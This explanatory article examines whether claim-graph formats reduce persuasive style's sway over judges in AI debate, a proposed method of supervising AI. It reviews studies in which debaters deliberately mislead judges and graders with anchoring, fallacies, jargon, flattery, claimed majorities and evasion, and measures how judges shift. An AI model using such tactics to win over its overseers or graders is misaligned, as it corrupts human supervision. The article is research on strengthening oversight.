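# Whether structured claim formats blunt persuasive style in AI debate

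## Debate, its judges and the two ways of recording an argument

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Debate is meant to address a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a language model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly. A rater who cannot spot the error in an answer will reward the answer anyway. In a debate, an opponent can win by pointing the error out. But judges respond to style as well as content. One suggested remedy is to replace the speeches with a graph of short claims, with links that show which claims support or attack others.

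### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the method as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and may be told, for example, to pick the agent who "said the most useful true thing". Training pushes each agent to maximise its chance of winning. The rules allow both agents to give the same answer, but in their experiments Irving and colleagues assigned one side the truth and the other a lie, and later experimenters have mostly done the same.

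Debate depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to determine whether this holds in a given setting. They illustrated the claim with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The judge never surveys every consideration about beaches, prices and weather. Alice would have used a better objection than the passport if she had one, so the line of argument the agents chose is evidence about all the others.

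That is why a weak judge might be enough. A novice at Go cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two equally strong players finish the game and then count the score. The 2018 paper also states the idea in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. Suppose a judge, H, can run only quick (polynomial-time) checks. Alone, H can decide the easy problems, the class P. If one agent supplies a solution x for H to check, H can decide problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify but may be hard to find. If an opponent can then respond with y, the first agent can guarantee a win only if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every y, where q is the question. This lets H decide problems one level above NP. With perfect play and a number of turns that grows polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE,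 the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

For example, Alice and Bob might debate how many primes lie below some huge number. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If her overall total is false, her figure for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he picks until they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to do some addition and test that number. Irving and colleagues called these results analogies, since real debaters do not play perfectly and real judges make mistakes. One of their worries was belief bias, people's tendency to evaluate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

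Their one completed experiment used no language. The debaters saw a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, each named the digit it was defending, and they took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels picked at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain depended on the format rule that the liar name a digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest side won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. Because the game left no room for eloquence, it is weak evidence about what happens when a person reads speeches.

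### One disputed point, or a whole transcript

In the prime-counting example, the judge's task gets smaller as the debate proceeds. The judge may see the whole exchange, but it follows a single line of argument, and an agent who jumps to a new line concedes. The verdict depends on the last small point. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical paper, also describes debate as a process that ends by narrowing to an easily verifiable claim.

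Experiments in natural language have mostly asked the judge to assess the whole debate instead. In the typical procedure described in *Verdict* (2025), which presents a software library for building AI judges, debaters exchange arguments for a set number of rounds, often three to five, and the judge then reviews the entire transcript and decides who was most convincing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave each debater three turns of up to 100 words. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, made participants mark all six speeches as read before they could vote.

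In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed testing debate with people in all three roles. They wanted judges to read completed transcripts so that a human debater's tone of voice, eye contact or hesitation would not reveal a lie.

A judge testing whether one number is prime doesn't need eloquence, but a judge with 600 words from two advocates has to decide which points matter, which replies succeeded and how it all adds up. At each of those steps, good phrasing can pass for good reasoning. Irving and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem. Under their rules, refuting one of an opponent's points is enough to win, but they feared that a judge who watched Alice refute Bob's weaker point might still believe his emotionally convincing one. Liu and colleagues have since found that manipulative rhetoric shifts people's verdicts towards the side that uses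 it.

### Consultancy, accuracy and persuasiveness

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Carro and colleagues let the judge question the consultant, and treat this setup as a stand-in for RLHF, in which the rater also hears from no opponent. If the experimenters assign the wrong answer half the time, a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%.

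For a debate to test supervision, the judge must also know less than the debaters. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a presentation from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a common way to create this gap, in which the expert has read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. Carro and colleagues instead paired a strong model with lay people and weaker models as judges.

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but barely changed under consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, a fall that narrowly missed statistical significance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that when researchers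 moved in 2024 to weak judges on mathematics, coding and logic, debate's lead over consultancy was smaller than in earlier work. The baseline that a claim graph would have to improve on is therefore inconsistent.

Persuasiveness is a separate quantity that measures how often the judge picks the answer a debater has to defend, whether or not it is right. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose one debater meets the same opponent on 100 questions and defends the right answer on 50 of them. The numbers below are invented.

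| Version of the debater | Wins when right (of 50) | Wins when wrong (of 50) | Persuasiveness | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 35 | 15 | 50% | 70% |
| With smoother delivery | 40 | 30 | 70% | 60% |
| With better use of evidence | 48 | 20 | 68% | 78% |

With smoother delivery, the debater wins 20 more debates, but the judge's accuracy falls by 10 percentage points because most of the new wins come on the wrong side. Better use of evidence makes the debater almost as persuasive as smoother delivery does, and it makes the judge more accurate. If *r* is the share of debates the debater wins when right and *w* is the share won when wrong, persuasiveness is (*r* + *w*)/2 and judge accuracy is 1/2 + (*r* − *w*)/2. Any extra win therefore raises persuasiveness, but accuracy rises only when *r* grows by more than *w*.

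### The transcript and the claim graph

A free-text transcript records a debate as ordinary speeches, in order. A claim graph records it as short claims (nodes) joined by links (edges), with each edge marked "supports" or "attacks". The claim graph for the holiday debate is very small.

| Node | Claim | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You should go to Alaska. | attacks 2 |
| 2 | You should go to Bali. | attacks 1 |
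| 3 | Your passport will not arrive in time for Bali. | attacks 2 |
| 4 | Expedited passport service takes only two weeks. | attacks 3 |

In a transcript, Bob might spend a paragraph on claim 4 and include a joke at Alice's expense, and the judge would have to infer that the paragraph answers claim 3. The graph shows explicitly that claim 4 answers claim 3, and it omits the joke.

Linking arguments in a graph and shortening their text are two separate changes. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) shows this by going from graph to dialogue. The study starts from annotated debates in the DebatePedia dataset, where labeled edges mark one argument as supporting or attacking another. It then removes every edge and lists the arguments in order of appearance, with their text unchanged, so that a language model has to infer the relations. A graph can therefore have clear edges and still hold full, polished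 prose in its nodes, so removing style requires shortening the nodes as well as drawing the links.

Graphs also differ in what their edges represent. *GRASP* (2026) uses attack graphs, built from AI debates on motions such as breaking up technology monopolies or abolishing the minimum wage. Each attack has a numerical strength that depends on an AI judge's reading, and an algorithm uses the whole graph to rank the arguments.

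After an informal debate between experts on quantum computing, capped at 3,000 words, Irving and Askell published both the full transcript and a pruned one without the paths that did not bear on the deciding line of argument. The pruned transcript is halfway between the two kinds of record. It is still a sequence of sentences, but readers do not have to separate the relevant arguments from the rest themselves.

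### What counts as style

A feature of an argument is style if it can change while the argument's claims, evidence and inferences stay the same. Fluency, tone and most wordiness fit this definition. Liu and colleagues built their debates on nearly the same division. For each speech, a content plan set what to argue and which evidence to use, and a style plan set how to express it. Their jargon condition is the clearest example of changing only style, since it replaces plain words with technical or legalistic ones and adds no information.

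Liu and colleagues' other conditions separate style from content less cleanly. To make a speech wordier, they added a supporting reason, so the longer speech also contained more argument. To exploit anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what one hears first, they changed where earlier information appeared in the speech. They made this change in the content plan, although order passes the test for style. They introduced logical fallacies, such as false dilemmas and hasty generalisations, through the style plan, although a fallacy fails the test because it is a bad inference. A faithful claim graph would keep a false dilemma, and it should, so that the opponent can attack it.

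Hedges are hard to classify as style or content. "The passport will arrive in two weeks" and "the passport will probably arrive in two weeks" differ in expressed confidence, which sounds like style, but they also differ in what would prove them wrong. For arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. Confidence stated this way is part of the claim, whereas a phrase like "as any sensible person can see" is style. An added example can also be either. It is content if it gives the judge a new case, and style if it only retells a known case more vividly. One workable rule is that two versions differ in content if an opponent could rebut one but not the other.

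### A question in two parts

Whether a claim graph reduces the influence of style on judges is a separate question from whether reducing that influence makes them more accurate. If style helps the right side win as often as the wrong one, removing it leaves accuracy unchanged. Style may even track the truth. Irving and Askell noticed this in a game where two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. A judge could give each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, and the honest player would find this easier with a real picture to describe, so fluency is a sign of honesty in that game. They regarded this as a flaw in the experiment, since an AI liar might be able to invent details just as easily.

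No single canonical source argues that structured formats reduce the influence of persuasive style, so the case has to be pieced together. The 2018 proposal kept statements short partly as a safeguard against an AI system that might manipulate a judge through text, and it expressed the hope that convincing a judge would mean revealing subtle points rather than "misleading salesmanship". Irving and Askell came closer to the case a year later, when they asked whether some restriction on debate would make it easier to judge. They suggested that people might do better with "calm, factual statements" than with debates designed to trigger strong emotions, but added that the opposite could be true. In the same list of open questions, they named argument mapping, which means diagramming claims and the reasons for them, as a possible way to train judges. They did not propose giving the judge a graph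 instead of the debate.

Researchers at OpenAI did turn to structured debates soon afterwards, but to curb evasion, which overlaps with style but isn't the same. When they had people argue over physics puzzles in free text, the dishonest side kept dodging questions and steering the discussion away from the weak parts of its argument. The new rules required each debater to list subclaims, and the debate continued on one disputed subclaim at a time.

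Liu and colleagues suggest structuring the judge's task by adapting checklists and scoring rubrics, so that a judge assesses the evidence, the logic and the replies before choosing a winner. They say this still needs testing. Work on argument graphs has produced many of the tools for structuring arguments, but for other purposes. *GRASP* uses argument graphs to produce stable rankings, and *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* uses them to test whether language models can follow the structure of an argument.

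## How style moves human and model judges

### People judging the same case in different styles

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a direct test of whether style sways people who judge AI debates. Language models argued over four short detective stories with known solutions, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The judges read only the debate, so they depended on the debaters for facts about the story.

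Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68 debates. The alterations were anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon and verbosity. Each appeared in two versions on the honest side and two on the dishonest side. Only the manipulated side's argument and rebuttal changed, not its opening speech. After exclusions, mostly for reading too fast, 369 people remained. Each judged one debate and got a 50-cent bonus for correctly naming the culprit.

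Verdicts moved towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). When the first speaker used the manipulation, 66.9% of judges sided with that speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used it. The 8.6 points are half that gap. Oddly, 70.8% sided with the first speaker in the plain debates, so all of the observed movement came from manipulations by the second speaker. However, only 72 people judged a plain debate, too few to support a firm conclusion about this pattern.

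| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval | Judges who spotted the manipulated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% |
| All four | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | 30% |

None of the four effects is statistically significant alone, since each rests on about 75 judges, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Only the jargon condition was pure style, and its interval includes zero. The significant result reflects a mixture of style and content, and a faithful claim graph would keep part of that mixture.

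Liu and colleagues also showed each altered debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore describe manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and an ordinary fluent speech may move people less. A debater trained against a judge would go through far harsher selection and might move people more. The analysis also has no term for the story, so the interval is little help in predicting how people would respond to a fifth story. Nobody judged the debates in a structured format, so the study cannot show whether a claim graph would have reduced the shift.

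Judges were about as accurate in the manipulated debates as in the plain ones. Based on the counts in the study's appendix, they named the culprit 153 times out of 297 (51.5%) in manipulated debates and 37 times out of 72 (51.4%) in plain ones. Overall accuracy didn't change because the manipulation helped whichever side used it. Judges were right about 60% of the time when the honest side was manipulative and about 43% of the time when the dishonest side was. In the earlier notation, *r* (wins when right) rose from 51% to 60%, and *w* (wins when wrong) rose from 49% to 57%.

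That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the judges were already close to guessing and had almost no accuracy to lose. The balance also came from the design, which gave both sides the manipulation equally often. If dishonest debaters relied on style more than honest ones, the 43% would be the more relevant figure.

Asked afterwards which side had seemed more biased, only 88 of the 297 judges named the right one. About 55% reported some bias in the manipulated debates, compared with 49% in the plain ones. The 88 voted for the biased side less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%), which could mean that noticing the bias helped them resist it. But the question came after the verdict, so some may simply have called the side they had just rejected biased. They were also no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%).

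Paying attention to evidence did not protect people either. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave a reason, but nearly all of those citing physical evidence had judged one of the two easier stories. In manipulated debates, the judges who cited physical evidence sided with the manipulator in 31 of 45 cases.

### A shift towards one side and a loss of discrimination

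The detective judges became more likely to side with whoever used the manipulation, but they did not get worse at finding the culprit. Style could also make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, measures this effect separately from bias towards one side.

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects one proposed answer at a time, based on an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers seem more likely to be right on average, but the impressions left by right and wrong answers overlap, so the judge needs a cutoff and accepts whatever lies above it. Discriminability, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cutoff, with zero halfway between the two averages. A judge with a lower *c* accepts answers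 more readily.

Both follow from two rates: the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, *W*, and the share of right answers the judge rejects, *R*.

*d′* = z(*W*) − z(*R*)

*c* = ½ [z(*W*) + z(*R*)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge who rejects 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0. If the same judge later rejects only 50% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, *d′* is still about 2, but *c* has fallen to −1. The judge can still tell right answers from wrong ones about as well, but now accepts too many answers. This shift alone lowers accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong answers from 84% to about 74%. A phrase that makes every answer look a little better has the same effect on *d′* and *c* as a judge becoming more lenient, so these measures can't show which one caused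 the shift.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used these measures on 14 AI models that can read both images and text. Each model judged whether a proposed answer to a question about an image was correct. The images included medical scans, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The models judged the same answers with no explanation, a plain justification, a chain of reasoning or a deliberately persuasive argument.

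| | No explanation | Plain justification | Chain of reasoning | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

The models accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when an explanation was attached. The averages for plain justifications give a shift in *c* from −0.46 to −0.84 and in *d′* from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge separately and got nearly the same result, with a clear shift towards acceptance (−0.39) and no clear change in discriminability. The shift had little effect on overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the extra right answers the models accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones.

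The averages combine judges that responded very differently to explanations. Among the eight open models, the share of wrong answers rejected fell by about 20 percentage points when the models saw an explanation. It fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models. It rose for the other two, by 2 to 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the kind of explanation, and by 6 to 11 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. Even on 70 easy questions, which the models answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, persuasive arguments still reduced the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

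The last two columns of the table complicate the case against persuasive style. The persuasive arguments drew on 41 techniques, and three AI raters scored all of them as more rhetorical than the plain justifications, but they worked no better. Across the 41 techniques, the correlation between how rhetorical an argument was and how much it moved the judges was zero. Text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing specific pushed the models slightly towards rejecting the answer, and an explanation borrowed from another question pushed them strongly that way. These judges responded to specific, relevant reasons to believe the answer, some of which were false. An opponent could rebut such reasons, so they count as content, and a claim graph would keep them.

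The task also resembles consultancy more than debate, because no opponent speaks. If two debaters give plausible explanations that raise the judge's confidence in their respective answers by the same amount, the effects cancel out and the verdict depends on discriminability. A shift distorts the verdict in a debate when it benefits only one side, as in the detective stories.

### Which cues move model judges

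Two other studies added cues to answers one at a time. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to grade incorrect solutions to mathematics problems on a scale from 0 to 5. They took the problems from six collections and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. They then added seven kinds of persuasive phrases that have no bearing on whether a solution is correct, including flattery, pleas for pity, claims that experts approve and claims that most people agree.

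Marks usually rose slightly. The detailed results for four of the judges give 24 comparisons for each kind of phrase. Appeals to reciprocity, which mention the effort behind the work, raised the average mark in 23 of them, appeals to consistency with the judge's past verdicts in 22, and appeals to pity in only 7. Where marks rose, the average increase ranged from 0.9% for pity to 3.6% for consistency, but these averages leave out every comparison in which the mark fell. The largest single increase was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average rose from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o often lowered its marks instead. When a solution claimed majority support, GPT-4o's marks fell by 2.6% to 6.5% across all six collections.

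Hwang and colleagues describe this as a serious vulnerability. The baseline marks seem at least as worrying, since GPT-4o gave these wrong solutions between 2.6 and 3.3 out of 5 before anyone tried to persuade it, though some partial credit may be fair. Because the judges marked only wrong solutions, the study doesn't show whether persuasion also makes them worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It does if right solutions gain less from the same phrases, but if they gain equally, the judges are more lenient and can still rank the work.

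They also ran a comparison closer to debate. One model, Qwen 2.5 14B, compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems, in both orders, with ties allowed. When appeals to consistency were added to one set of solutions, its win rate rose from 36% to 42%. The other set's win rate barely changed, from 41% to 40.5%, so in this small test nearly all the new wins came from pairs the judge had previously called ties.

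Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested newer judges on a longer list of cues. They compared seven language models with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Each judge picked the better of two responses, then picked again after the researchers added a cue to one response or swapped their order. Some judges give different verdicts when shown the same prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtracted those reversals from the total. They called a judge biased on a test only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the remainder was above 5 in 100 verdicts.

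Every typed model was biased on at least three of the twelve tests, and one was biased on eight. Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the better response was rewritten in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed model fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models were also biased by tone. The fall in accuracy needs careful interpretation because both responses in each pair reached the correct answer. The better one was only clearer and more coherent, and an emotional rewrite can easily make a text less clear, as Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge. The result shows that judges changed their view of which correct answer was better written, but it provides little evidence about whether tone could persuade them to accept a false one.

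One cue, an invented citation, made judges less likely to pick the response that contained it. The typical typed model picked the better response 66% of the time without a citation, 81% when the worse response had one, and 41% when the better response had one. Accuracy averaged 61% across the two placements, not far below the original 66%, so most of the effect was a shift away from whichever response had the citation. A test that put citations only on worse responses would have suggested that they made these judges more accurate.

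The most encouraging change since 2024 is that the order of the two responses affects language models' verdicts less. Beyond what chance reversals explain, swapping the responses changed 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the five language models from 2026. Order biased all eight typed models, and claims of majority support biased five of them but none of the 2026 language models. Still, several typed models are language models with a different output stage, and largely the same prompts changed the verdicts of the typed models and the 2026 language models.

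### How people and models compare

So far, no cue in these experiments clearly moves both people and current language models in the same direction, partly because the experiments tested different things. Liu and colleagues did run six models on the same debates as their human judges, but they had chosen those debates for their effect on those models, so comparing the models with the people would be circular.

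Length is the closest thing to a style cue that human and model judges share. People favoured the wordier debater by 11.1 points, an effect that just missed significance before correction for multiple tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured padded answers, but the five language models from 2026 marked padding down, so much that a padded version of the better answer could lose to a worse one. The materials also differed, in that the wordier detective speeches contained an additional reason, which a judge could reasonably give some weight.

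The effects of speaking order are hard to compare. The detective judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. On the scale used for the manipulations, that is a shift of about 11 points, roughly the same as for verbosity. But within each story, the same side opened every version of the debate. The honest side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the stories varied a lot in difficulty, so the human figure may partly reflect which side had the better case in each story. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the same two responses, so their order effects are real.

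Models may handle bad reasoning better than human judges do. The detective judges leaned towards speakers who used fallacies, though not significantly. When Lukassen and colleagues broke the reasoning in the better of two responses, the typical typed model correctly lowered the probability it gave that response, by 0.83. However, the models' task involved broken steps in school mathematics and science, which are presumably easier to catch than a false dilemma about a missing necklace.

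In these four studies, claimed majorities and emotional tone were tested only on models. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which invented references and rich formatting swayed both people and models.

### Telling judges to ignore style

Warning a model judge about persuasion only partly works, which is one reason to use a claim graph. Hwang and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 14B to disregard attempts at persuasion and mark only the solution. The warning weakened the effect of appeals to consistency and pity but did little against appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the model to reason before giving a mark tended to make the bias worse, because the persuasive language appeared in its reasoning.

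Lukassen and colleagues instructed every judge in their comparison to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants that wrote them. All eight typed models still changed verdicts when the order changed. The 2026 language models mostly didn't, but the two older ones did under the same instructions, so the improvement must come from the models. The 2026 models still penalised longer responses. No judge was tested without the instructions, so how much they helped is unknown.

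Cai and colleagues had better results with instructions about the decision itself. They tested five prompts on ten of their models as the models read persuasive arguments. Telling the models to decide conservatively increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and telling them to answer the question before judging increased it by 13%. The effect depended heavily on the model. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate of Gemma 3-12B by 22.7 percentage points and lowered that of InternVL3.5-8B by 1 point.

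The evidence for people is indirect, because Liu and colleagues gave their judges no such warning. They did ask how familiar each judge was with the kind of manipulation in the debate, and familiarity made no difference to how often judges followed the manipulation.

Changing what the judge sees can remove a bias that an instruction cannot. Lukassen and colleagues asked the typed models about each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the two probabilities so that order could not favour either response. The case for a claim graph rests on the same idea of removing a cue instead of asking the judge to overlook it. However, removing the order effect entirely improved accuracy only modestly, with changes of between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points depending on the model.

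## What turning a speech into a claim graph removes

### A worked conversion

Showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders removes one cue. Converting a speech into a claim graph should remove several at once. The graph of the holiday debate has four nodes so far: go to Alaska (1), go to Bali (2), the passport will not arrive in time for Bali (3), and expedited passport service takes only two weeks (4). Suppose that Alice, who is arguing for Alaska, now gives this invented speech:

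> Let's be realistic: Bali is out of the question. You fly in 16 days, and your passport has expired. My opponent breezily promises a new one in two weeks. But the passport office quotes two to three weeks for expedited service, and that excludes delivery. One applicant waited five weeks, so nobody can trust the office's figures anyway. Picture yourself at the kitchen table, refreshing a tracking page while your plane takes off without you. The passport will obviously not arrive in time. It just won't. Alaska requires no passport at all.

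The conversion takes five steps.

1. Split the speech into claims. There are twelve, counting repetitions, from "Bali is out of the question" to "Alaska requires no passport".
2. Delete the connecting prose. "Let's be realistic", "breezily", "anyway" and "obviously" go, and so does the scene at the kitchen table. The missed plane is a more vivid way of saying that the passport will be late, and Bob could not rebut one without rebutting the other.
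3. Merge repetitions. Alice says twice that the passport will not arrive, which is already node 3. Bob's promise is node 4. "Bali is out of the question" adds nothing to node 3's existing attack on node 2. Seven new claims remain.
4. Mark each claim as supporting or attacking another.
5. Attach whatever evidence there is.

| Node | Claim | Edge | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | You fly in 16 days. | supports 3 | Flight booking |
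| 6 | Your passport has expired. | supports 3 | The passport |
| 7 | The passport office quotes two to three weeks for expedited service. | attacks 4 | The office's published times |
| 8 | The office's figure excludes delivery. | supports 3 | The office's published times |
| 9 | One applicant waited five weeks. | supports 10 | None |
| 10 | Nobody can trust the office's figures. | attacks 4 and 7 | None |
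| 11 | Alaska requires no passport. | supports 1 | None |

Alice's speech had 92 words, and the new nodes have 40. The nodes leave out her sneer at Bob, her air of certainty, her vivid scene and her repeated conclusion, but keep every claim that Bob could answer separately, including the bad one about the applicant who waited five weeks.

The graph also makes one of Alice's mistakes easier to see. She used claim 10 against Bob's two weeks, but it counts equally against claim 7, her own best evidence. A listener could easily miss this in the speech. The graph shows it only because the converter drew an edge from claim 10 to claim 7, which a converter who recorded only the attacks Alice intended would have left out.

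Other steps need judgement too. Someone else might read the kitchen-table sentence as a claim that a missed flight would ruin the whole holiday, so even a small risk of a late passport matters. Bob could rebut that claim by saying the ticket is refundable. Because it can be rebutted, the sentence counts as content, and deleting it would unfairly weaken Alice's case.

### What happens to each channel of style

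| Channel | Effect of the conversion | What can still reach the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Mostly removes it | A well-turned sentence inside a node |
| Expressed confidence | Weakens it | Flat, unhedged wording |
| Length | Weakens it | The number of nodes |
| Order | Weakens it | A node's place on the screen or in a list |
| Repetition | Removes it if the converter notices | A paraphrase that passes for a new claim |
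| Tone | Mostly removes it | Loaded words inside a claim |
| Framing | Keeps most of it | The choice of topics and terms |

Much of a speech's fluency comes from its transitions, which a claim graph leaves out. Its tone comes mainly from asides such as "breezily", which the second step removes.

Expressed confidence is harder to deal with. Deleting "obviously" from node 3 still leaves a flat claim that the passport will not arrive, although on Alice's own figures it might. Deleting hedges would make "probably two weeks" look as certain as "two weeks". A graph can keep the hedge or record confidence in a separate field, but a debater can then use the wording or the number to impress the judge.

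Turning a speech into a claim graph removes padding, but length still shows up as the number of nodes. A debater who has more to say gets more nodes, and so does one who splits a single claim into several.

A claim graph doesn't remove order completely, because one node still has to appear at the top of a screen or first in the text a language model reads. But experimenters can shuffle a graph's nodes and show it again, whereas a speech would be hard to follow with its sentences shuffled. They could therefore measure the effect of order and average it out.

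Framing survives the conversion to a claim graph best. In node 4, Bob says that expedited service takes "only" two weeks. He could have given the same fact the opposite slant by saying that it would use up 14 of the 16 days left. The larger framing effect comes from what the debaters choose to discuss. Alice talks about passports and never mentions beaches or prices, so the graph fills up with nodes about passports, and a judge may conclude that passports matter most.

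### Anchoring, fallacies, jargon and verbosity

The manipulations that Liu and colleagues tested in their detective debates would fare differently under this conversion.

Anchoring should lose the most influence, because it depended on where information appeared in a speech. Two versions of a speech with the same claims and links in a different order would become the same graph, apart from the layout of the nodes. The opening speeches would still keep some of their influence, because each debater opened with preselected facts that favoured its side, and the graph would contain those facts.

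A claim graph would remove only part of the verbosity, because the extra reason in each wordier speech would become an extra node. That is the right outcome if the reason is good, but if it is weak, a judge impressed by the number of supporting claims would still lean towards the wordier side.

Turning a speech into a claim graph would not remove jargon, because jargon can be short enough to fit in any node. "Documentary non-compliance precludes embarkation" is only four words long. Replacing it with "you cannot board without a valid passport" takes a separate translation step, and the translator has to know whether the technical version adds meaning, as it might in medicine or law.

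Fallacies would survive as well, but some would be easier to spot. Liu and colleagues gave their debaters seven to choose from, and these leave different marks on a graph:

- A hasty generalisation becomes a weak support edge, like the one from the single applicant (9) to the claim that nobody can trust the office (10).
- The post hoc fallacy, which treats whatever came first as the cause, also becomes a weak support edge.
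- The genetic fallacy, which dismisses a claim because of where it came from, becomes a weak attack edge.
- A straw man attacks something the opponent never said, so the attack has no node to point to.
- Begging the question assumes the conclusion as a reason for itself. Once the converter merges repetitions, the reason and the conclusion are one node, and the edge loops back to where it started.
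- A false dilemma can fit inside one node, such as "either the colonel took the necklace or Fiona did". The edges may be fine and the claim false.
- A false moral equivalence can also sit in a single node, as a claim that two very different acts are equally bad.

Software could flag an attack with no target or an edge that loops back on itself. A judge still has to catch the other fallacies by noticing that a link or a claim is bad. Labeling a bad inference "supports" may also make it look better than it did in the speech, because the label seems to come from the format rather than the debater.

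### Two existing formats

Some formats avoid conversion by having AI systems write structured arguments from the start. One is the Grounded Debate Protocol, which Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, designed for groups of AI agents that answer medical questions by majority vote. They wanted to stop agents from making vague clinical claims, adopting each other's answers without engaging with the evidence, and copying explanations while drifting off topic. Agents using the protocol fill in up to three fields:

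- CLAIM: a single clinical assertion that could be shown to be false.
- GROUND: a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim.
- STANCE: AGREE, DISAGREE or EXTEND, directed at a specific claim by another agent, with a one-sentence justification. An agent that disagrees must supply a ground of its own.

Three agents first answer the question separately, using only CLAIM and GROUND. Each then reads the other two answers and responds, adding STANCE. Under the instructions, agents should change their answer only if they find a factual error in their own reasoning or another agent gives a more compelling ground, not merely because others disagree. The fields correspond closely to a claim graph, with a claim as a node, its ground as a supporting node, and a stance as an edge.

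Wang and Yang illustrate the difference with a patient whose fasting blood glucose was 140 mg/dL on two consecutive tests. In the ordinary debate, two agents correctly choose metformin but refer vaguely to the "clinical picture" and endorse each other's reasoning. Under the protocol, one agent cites the diagnostic threshold for diabetes, 126 mg/dL on two occasions, and the other cites a guideline that recommends metformin as the first treatment.

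In the same example, the first agent also disagrees with the second about insulin, while the second "reaffirms" metformin. The example omits the agents' opening answers, so the first agent may be attacking a claim the second never made. The protocol requires every stance to have a target, but software extracts the fields only afterwards, for analysis, and does not check that the target exists. Nothing checks that a guideline contains what an agent attributes to it either, so a ground is weaker than a verified quote.

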